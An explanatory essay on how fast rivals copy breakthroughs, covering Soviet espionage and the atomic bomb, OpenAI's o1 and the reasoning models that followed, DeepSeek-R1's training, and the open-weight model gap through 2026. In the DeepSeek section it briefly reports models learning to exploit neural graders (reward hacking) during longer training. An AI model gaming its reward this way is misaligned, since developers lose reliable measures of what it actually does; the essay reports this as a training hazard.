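An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, either plutonium or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Each nucleus that splits emits two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei they hit. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface. A larger lump has more material for its surface area, so a larger share of them hit other nuclei.

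If each splitting causes an average of *k* new ones, a single splitting leads to *k*ⁿ splittings in the *n*th round. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction soon dies out. If *k* is 2, the 80th round splits about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium-235, and all 80 rounds take about a millionth of a second. The *critical mass* is the amount of material at which *k* reaches 1. Even slightly less than that will not explode.

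That is why people often cite the bomb to support the missing-piece argument. Even Christiano, who usually expects gradual progress, calls it the "marquee example" of a threshold in his essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. Nobody could make a cheaper atomic bomb by accepting a weaker or less reliable one, so the bomb had no crude early versions of the kind he expects for most technologies.

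The bomb was so much more powerful than earlier explosives because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. Critical mass doesn't explain the difference, because ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates the jump to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram.

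The jump in cost was much smaller, if there was one. AI Impacts roughly estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton.

The industrial work also had no threshold. About 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went to building factories and producing the nuclear material. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from the rest, and plutonium has to be made in reactors. Both accumulate gradually, so a country with nine-tenths of a critical mass has done most of the work, but it has no weapon and outsiders may see no sign of one. Its rivals will be surprised when it succeeds, even if its own engineers have watched the stock grow for years.

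### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the spies

Soviet leaders heard about the bomb long before they took it seriously. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet program, reports that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, later went to Los Alamos, the American design laboratory, and gave the Soviets the planned date of the first test. But Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that the West had planted the reports to make the Soviet Union waste money. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had been running a modest program with scarce resources since 1943.

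After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." The Soviet Union had already received information that a bomb was possible, but it took another four years to believe it. The Americans could not use the bomb without removing those doubts.

The American government made some of the method public six days after Hiroshima, when it published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens. He covered the production of nuclear material in general terms, but warned that security kept him from discussing many matters in the chapter on the bomb. Time's *Atomic Age* still found some hints in the report, such as the need to bring small masses together quickly inside a heavy casing that holds them in place while the explosion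 gets going. Sonicbomb, an amateur history site, claims that the report helped Soviet scientists mainly by showing them which approaches to avoid. That is plausible, but the site is weak evidence for it.

The spies supplied what Smyth left out. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. The bomb worked by implosion, meaning that ordinary explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium until its nuclei were close enough together to sustain a chain reaction. Fuchs was the most important source, but there were others at Los Alamos. The youngest, Ted Hall, was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets. Historians identified a fourth spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019).

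Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where the information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work themselves. They had their own design, but Yuli Khariton, who led the design bureau, told The Independent that they copied the American one first because it was "a bomb we already knew would work".

### Waiting for plutonium

Beria had the plan 46 months before the Soviet test. Most of that time went into obtaining the plutonium.

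The Soviet Union's first difficulty was getting uranium. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. People thought uranium was rare, largely because nobody had looked very hard for it. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Union got its first supplies from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, then found deposits in Central Asia and mined them with prison labor.

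The reactors needed very pure uranium metal and very pure graphite to slow the neutrons, and Soviet industry had trouble producing either in quantity. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor, which used about 46 tons of uranium metal, started on Christmas Day 1946, more than 16 months after Hiroshima. A much larger reactor for making plutonium followed in June 1948. doc.surf's *Soviet atomic bomb project* dates the first separated plutonium metal to mid-1949, so the bomb was ready within weeks or a few months of the plutonium becoming available.

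This suggests that the last step, building and debugging the weapon, took little extra time. Soviet physicists could check the stolen design while they waited for plutonium. Espionage helped only partly with the factories, which still had to be built.

The Soviets took about as long as the Americans to get from a first reactor to a bomb test. The Americans started their first reactor in Chicago on December 2, 1942, and tested a bomb 31 months later. The Soviets took 32 months. They had a proven design to follow, but the Americans had a far richer economy, and the two advantages may have roughly canceled out. The two countries' first reactors were already four years apart, which accounts for the whole lag.

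The Soviet Union partly made up for its poverty through coercion. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project. Gordin argues that Stalin could neglect civilian needs and strip Eastern Europe of industrial equipment without facing unrest at home, which let him speed up the industrial work far more than Groves expected.

### How much time the spies saved

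Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that espionage saved it roughly two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions estimates of about two years.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can measure how much time spying saved the Soviets. They didn't entirely trust the stolen information and redid all the work themselves, so the records don't show how long they would have needed without it. He also argues that producing the nuclear material is most of the work of building a bomb. The Soviets had some stolen information about that too, but had to work out most of it on their own.

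If the design was ready long before the plutonium, drawings of the bomb can't account for a two-year saving. If spies did save that much time, they probably saved most of it by showing which ways of making nuclear material had worked. Kurchatov could then commit scarce uranium and labor to those methods early. He wrote that espionage had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

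Participants in the Soviet program had reason to play down the spies' contribution, and intelligence officers had reason to exaggerate it. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists was responsible for the first bomb. Shamberg (2001) makes a similar argument in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, but calls the stolen information very valuable. He emphasizes that the Soviet Union had strong nuclear physics before the war, including Europe's first cyclotron (a particle accelerator) and a generation of physicists who had worked in leading Western laboratories.

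These positions conflict less than they seem to. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could use the information so well because their own research was already advanced by 1941. That fits Mansfield's finding that firms with large research budgets adopt outside technology fastest.

American scientists who opposed tighter secrecy in the late 1940s argued that the only real secret was that the bomb worked, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Groves and other well-informed generals thought secrecy could still make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, even if it couldn't prevent one. Wellerstein sees some merit in both arguments. The Soviet case supports the scientists' view that the monopoly couldn't be permanent, and Groves's view of which parts of the work would take the time.

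### What the monopoly was worth

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but for most of that time it had few of them. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers than Holloway does.

| Year | Holloway | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 56 | 110 |
| 1949 | | 235 |

Some of the difference may come from what each count treats as a complete weapon. Few Americans knew the size of the stockpile at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the country's atomic energy law, complained that only a few officials knew whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

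The United States also had limited ability to use the bombs it built. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that the country lacked an organization that could assemble a bomb at short notice, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The bombs weighed over five tons, and a trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one. Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36* notes that the bombers were too slow to escape jet fighters and couldn't reach their targets from the continental United States. By January 1949, according to Weapons and Warfare, the Air Force had more than 120 suitable aircraft but only six assembly teams. Production of the first mass-produced bomb, the Mark 4, started that March, five months before the Soviet test, so the Americans took almost as long to go from a first bomb to mass production as the Soviets took to copy the bomb.

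Fuchs had told the Soviets how few bombs the United States had, so Stalin could take a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe with some confidence. Carnegie Quarterly also reports that American leaders never devised a clear strategy for winning concessions with the bomb. Espionage thus shortened the American lead and reduced its value while it lasted.

Most American officials also thought they had more time. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that a secret Soviet program would probably need 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946, which was still too long but much closer. As late as September 1948, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves, for instance, knew about the uranium monopoly. He also knew more than most about Soviet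 spying, but seems not to have taken it into account. American planners assumed the atomic monopoly would last about a decade when they designed their policy of containing the Soviet Union, which may help explain why they didn't hurry to build up the stockpile.

Christiano thinks the United States probably could have turned its lead into lasting dominance by stopping the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but chose not to push. He guesses that a four-year lead was enough for that and a two-year lead would not have been. In the discussion below *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one reply cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, as a contemporary who held a similar view. Another suggests that Americans found it politically unacceptable to kill millions of people in a war that nobody could call self-defense.

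Others doubt that the United States had the means to keep its monopoly by force. Its bombs were too few to cripple a large industrial country, Soviet fighters would have shot down many of the bombers, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response. The Soviet program was also spread over secret sites that American planners couldn't locate. Even after a successful attack, keeping the monopoly would have meant inspecting every country that might build a reactor, including allies, for decades.

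The doubters seem to be right about 1945 to 1948, given the stockpile, but their case weakens quickly after that. Holloway thinks that without its spies the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb. In that case, the United States would still have been the only country with the bomb in 1950, when Gartner counts 369 weapons, and for at least part of 1951, when he counts 549 active ones. The arsenal was growing fastest just as the monopoly ended, so two more years of monopoly might have been worth more than the first four.

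## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it didn't tell its rivals how it had trained the model to reason through hard problems. Several of them already had strong language models, thousands of chips and experienced staff, and within 24 weeks six rivals had released reasoning models of their own. Soviet physicists, by contrast, had the design of an atomic bomb years before they had the plutonium for one.

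### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Its main announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), also includes scores for o1, a stronger version that the company was still preparing for release.

The largest gains were in mathematics. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question exam for the strongest high school students. On the 2024 exams, with one attempt per problem, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the problems, o1-preview solved 45 percent, and o1 solved 74 percent.

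Other skills improved less, which suggests that better reasoning helped mainly with technical work. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o scored 88 percent and o1 scored 91. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for math, programming and data analysis, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

OpenAI described its method in only a few sentences. It had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes out. Two charts showed o1's AIME score rising smoothly with compute, one as OpenAI increased the compute used for this training and the other as it increased the compute used to answer each question.

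Users could get better answers from o1 by letting it think longer or try more often. When o1 attempted each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose from 74 to 83 percent. Using a scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

OpenAI didn't publish the training problems, the rules for rewarding answers, the algorithm or the amount of compute. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by a model. It gave several reasons, including "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. A rival that could collect many raw chains of thought could train its own model on them. The announcement included a few complete examples, which showed competitors what successful reasoning looked like but were far too few to train on.

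### Six rivals in 24 weeks

The table lists the first reasoning model from each of the six rivals, along with DeepSeek's full release.

| Date | Model | Developer | Release | Weights | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | Preview | Closed | 69 |
| November 27, 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Preview | Open | 76 |
| December 19, 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Preview | Closed | 98 |
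| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Full | Open | 130 |
| January 20, 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | Gradual rollout | Closed | 130 |
| February 17, 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | Preview | Closed | 158 |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Full | Closed | 165 |

For its first reasoning model, DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Dataconomy (2024) gives the claimed MATH score as 91.6 percent, above o1-preview's 85.5 but below the 94.8 that OpenAI had reported for o1. Outsiders couldn't check the claim thoroughly, because DeepSeek hadn't yet published detailed results and the model was available only through its chat service. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* notes that DeepSeek promised to release the model openly but gave no date. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek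 let users watch the reasoning as the model produced it.

A week later, Alibaba's Qwen team released the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview. Its documentation, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, warns that the model could switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching an answer. The team released the full version, QwQ-32B, in March 2025.

The six rivals' first releases came an average of 116 days after o1-preview. Like the averages for physical products, this figure leaves out everyone who took longer or never succeeded. The French company Mistral released its first reasoning model in June 2025, about nine months after o1-preview. Including it would raise the average to about four and a half months.

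The lag also depends on what counts as the first success. DeepSeek released R1 46 days after OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024. But o1 was already working on September 12, when OpenAI published o1's scores, so 130 days is the better figure for R1. Even that is probably too short. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

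Release dates can also make copying look slower than it was. Epoch repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The report is unconfirmed, though Epoch finds it plausible. If it is true, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet improving the model and preparing a product, or chose to wait.

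### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek trained its model. The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained. It has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them to process each word fragment, and had trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. When instructed to reason before answering, it solved 15.6 percent of the 2024 AIME problems.

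The researchers then collected roughly 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic that a computer could grade. For a math problem, the model had to put its final answer in a marked place, and a program gave a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't. For a programming problem, the computer ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned a second reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, whatever the reasoning said. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them.

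They didn't reward any particular way of reasoning. They also avoided grading these problems with another neural network, because a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes (reward hacking).

The training algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

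*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its *advantage*, or how much better it did than the group's average. Standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. If three of the four answers had been right, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because the rewards are all the same.

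The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to increase

*J* = average of min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β*D*

where *ρ* is the probability of an answer under the adjusted model, divided by its probability when the model first wrote it. The *clip* function keeps *ρ* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much at once. If ε is 0.2 and the correct answer becomes one and a half times as probable, it contributes 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 to the average, not 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60. In training R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a much looser limit, because a tight one discarded too much of the signal.

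The last term, *D*, measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced every 400 steps. They set the term's weight, β, to 0.001, so it only slightly restrained changes to the model.

GRPO was mainly a way to save money. The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. In a test on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning, so a rival without GRPO could have used PPO at a higher cost.

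The first result was R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, more than five million answers in all. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of either. Its scores and the length of its answers jumped after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 word fragments.

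R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English with Chinese and its reasoning was difficult to read. The researchers fixed this in four further stages:

1. They had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the readable, correct solutions. Human annotators and another language model rewrote these in a more natural style, and the researchers trained the base model on the result. The AIME score of this version was only 59.0 percent.
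2. They applied GRPO again, with an added reward for staying in one language, which raised the score to 74.0 percent.
3. They used this version to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on all of them. The score rose to 78.1 percent.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined the checkable problems with rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. This produced R1, which scored 79.8 percent.

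The final round was mainly meant to improve R1's general helpfulness, rather than to add the last two points to its AIME score. It raised R1's score on ArenaHard, which tests helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, argues that DeepSeek could use the less reliable judging models only once R1 could already reason well. Even then, the researchers used them for only 400 steps, because longer training encouraged reward hacking.

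Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and the later reinforcement learning took about 80 hours. DeepSeek put the cost of these runs and of creating the examples at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, the pre-training of the base model and earlier experiments, including trials on a smaller model that gave the team confidence to proceed.

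### How close R1 came to o1

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which o1 outscored experts with doctorates. The first three rows come from OpenAI's announcement and the last three from DeepSeek, which used OpenAI's published figures for o1 because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

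| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1, September 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| o1, December 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek's R1 roughly tied with o1 in mathematics, leading on AIME by about a tenth of a problem on a 15-question exam. On GPQA it was four points behind o1 and slightly behind even o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

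R1 also roughly matched o1 on programming contests and on a test of fixing real software bugs, but scored 53 percent to o1's 62 on Aider, a code-editing test. The largest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where R1 scored 30 percent and o1 scored 47. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 tied with o1 and a Google model for first place in a ranking that adjusts for answer style, a few days after R1's release.

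These comparisons aren't exact. DeepSeek measured GPT-4o at 74.6 percent on its 500-problem version of MATH, while OpenAI had reported 60.3, so differences in the companies' testing methods may change scores by more than the gap between R1 and o1. R1's training data may also have included some test problems, although DeepSeek deleted about six million texts in mathematics alone to try to remove them. DeepSeek acknowledges that its filter couldn't catch paraphrased test problems.

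A cleaner test is the 2024 Chinese national high school olympiad, which took place after the July 2024 cutoff for V3's training data. R1 scored 78.8 percent, close to its AIME score, so its mathematical ability probably didn't come from memorized answers. DeepSeek had no o1 result for that exam, but OpenAI's smaller o1-mini scored 67.6 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1. Its figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which it calls a speculative guess. That guess assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute on the later training. If both figures are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 with about a tenth of the compute. The estimates mostly reflect how much compute each company used for pre-training, so they don't show that DeepSeek found a more efficient way to teach reasoning.

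### Copying or parallel work

Other laboratories were working toward reasoning models before September 2024. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes combining language models with the reinforcement learning behind DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a long-standing goal of many leading laboratories. Anthropic was already having its models write thoughts that users couldn't see, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. But a model can write hidden thoughts without having learned, through thousands of rounds of trial and error, to write ones that help it.

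Researchers had also published most of the ideas. In 2022, a Google team led by Jason Wei showed that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described STaR, a method in which a model repeatedly attempts problems and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek researchers published GRPO in a paper on mathematical problem solving in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

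DeepSeek also had much of the base model, V3, under way. V3's training data runs to July 2024, which suggests that the company planned the model before it heard about o1. It released V3 on December 26 and R1 only 25 days later.

Despite this evidence, o1 seems to have influenced rivals. If the laboratories had been advancing independently at about the same pace, one or two of them might have released a comparable model before OpenAI. None did, and then six followed within 24 weeks. The timing could be a coincidence if base models and chips became good enough for everyone at once, but the simpler explanation is that o1's announcement made rivals change their priorities.

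The rivals also measured themselves against OpenAI. DeepSeek's first announcement compared its model with o1-preview and included a chart of AIME scores rising with the length of the model's reasoning, similar to one OpenAI had published ten weeks earlier. In *QwQ*, a note on Alibaba's preview, the programmer Willison (2024) calls the model "clearly inspired" by o1. This shows that OpenAI influenced its rivals' goals, but not that they copied its method, since a company can target a rival's product without knowing how it was made.

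OpenAI hasn't published its method, so it is still unclear whether DeepSeek's resembles it. DeepSeek may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues report that V3's web data contained many answers written by those models, though they say they didn't include them on purpose. DeepSeek's critics have made stronger accusations about distillation, which is different from reconstructing a method.

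Rivals most likely developed the method largely from their own work and published research, and learned from o1 that it was worth the effort. The time they took still counts as an imitation lag, as it did for Claude and Casale, who designed their own ammonia processes.

### What proof was worth

Epoch AI compares the effect of o1 to that of the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realize they can do it too and put more effort into it. Rivals had heard some rumors before the launch. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) mentions earlier talk of a model codenamed "strawberry". But a rumor is a weak reason to commit scarce compute, and Soviet leaders similarly doubted their own spies' reports.

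The announcement showed rivals that reasoning models were possible and that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought could produce them. Researchers had several other options, such as searching systematically through partial solutions or training a second model to judge each step. A laboratory could now try OpenAI's approach first, much as Kurchatov could concentrate on the ways of making plutonium that had worked for the Americans. The charts also showed that performance kept improving as OpenAI added compute, which made a large training run a safer investment.

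It is hard to measure how much time this saved. DeepSeek released no reasoning model in the seven months between publishing GRPO and the release of o1-preview, then released a preview of one ten weeks later. This timing is consistent with a large effect, but the preview might already have been nearly ready. The report about Anthropic would be stronger evidence if confirmed, because two weeks is hardly enough time to do more than apply existing tools to a newly promising idea.

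The later steps of copying were unusually short because reasoning could be added to a finished base model. Once DeepSeek had the base model, the training problems and the software, the reinforcement learning took less than 12 days of computer time. By comparison, Epoch AI argues that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovation might need about three months to train a new model, which is a reasonable estimate when the innovation changes pre-training.

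By publishing its method, DeepSeek further reduced the work left for rivals. Guo and colleagues concluded that the essentials were hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute for reinforcement learning. On March 5, 2025, 44 days after R1's release, the Qwen team released the full QwQ-32B. According to Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, the team claimed performance comparable to R1's with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion. Qwen had released a preview before R1 came out, so it can't have owed all of this to DeepSeek. DeepSeek also showed that small models could learn much of R1's reasoning by training on its outputs.

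Reasoning is the development in this period most like the chain in the bicycle example. DeepSeek multiplied its base model's AIME score by five with a stage of training that cost about $202,000 in chip rental. But reasoning had no threshold like the atomic bomb's. OpenAI's charts show that partly trained versions of o1 already had part of the benefit, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 39 percent of the AIME problems without this training, four times as many as GPT-4o. The training was also cheap and its ingredients were mostly public, which made it a good missing piece but also easy for rivals to copy.

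### OpenAI had already moved on

OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 appeared. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 96.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and 87.7 percent of GPQA Diamond, well above both o1 and R1. The public couldn't use the full model until April 2025, but it already existed when commentators declared that DeepSeek had caught up.

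OpenAI announced o1 and then, 99 days later, o3. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1's announcement, so it was still behind OpenAI even though it had matched o1's published results in mathematics. The method that produced o1 also gave OpenAI an obvious way to keep improving, which was to use more reinforcement learning.

Reasoning soon became an ordinary feature rather than a separate kind of product. Anthropic built it into Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a mode users could switch on, and DeepSeek now lists "Thinking Mode" among the features in its developer documentation. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview from its API and is phasing out o1.

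## The gap between closed and open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but that figure covers one advance and one follower. To estimate how far open-weight models generally trail, researchers compare each new one with earlier closed models. Their estimates for 2023 to 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the variation comes from how they measure the gap.

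### Counting the days

The machine learning author Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day the public could use a closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although Moonshot's model had not changed. A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

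The gap is smallest on the days open-weight models are released, so measuring only then understates it. Raschka's release-day lags were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

The frontier also rises in steps, because developers release models weeks or months apart, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* points out that counting from the release of the lower-scoring model overestimates the gap, while counting from the higher-scoring one underestimates it. Kimi K3's gap on the ECI is therefore 5.3 months by the first count and 4.4 by the second. Raschka also counts from the higher-scoring model but gets 95 days for Kimi K3, more than a month less, probably because he uses a different index.

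### Why eight points can mean four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by 3.5 months on average since January 2023, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In a May 2026 update, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2026.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent. The frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points should take 6.4 months.

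The discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. ECI scores have a margin of error, so Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap grew from four months to six, close to what the points imply.

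Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, shows how much the rule for deciding when one model matches another can matter. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 18, 2025). On scores alone, it was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, but the two models' error ranges overlap heavily. If K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with OpenAI's models of December 2025, the first stronger models were those Anthropic and OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, and the gap shrinks to two and a half months.

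The generous rule gives the shortest gap consistent with the data, so four months is closer to a lower limit than to a best guess. For the same reason, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened. The increase is also well within the first estimate's range, and Epoch averaged over score levels in October but over days in May.

### Public and private tests

Some of a public benchmark's questions may end up in a model's training data, and developers can try many versions of the model and keep whichever scores best. They have a harder time preparing for questions they can't see.

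A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

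Tuning to public tests is the obvious explanation for the difference, but problems with the private benchmarks may account for some of it. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup at the host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped closed models reach that benchmark's thresholds early.

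The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. It reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup. The table shows the percentages for three benchmarks from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

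| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on PortBench, the private one. Tuning explains only part of that difference, because PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for a strong model to stand out. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, every model is so close to the top that the scores hardly differ. Still, while Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which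 OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### Hacking skills

Governments watch the gap in cyberattack skills most closely, because it indicates how long defenders have before anyone can download a capability that now exists only behind a company's safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways, described in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

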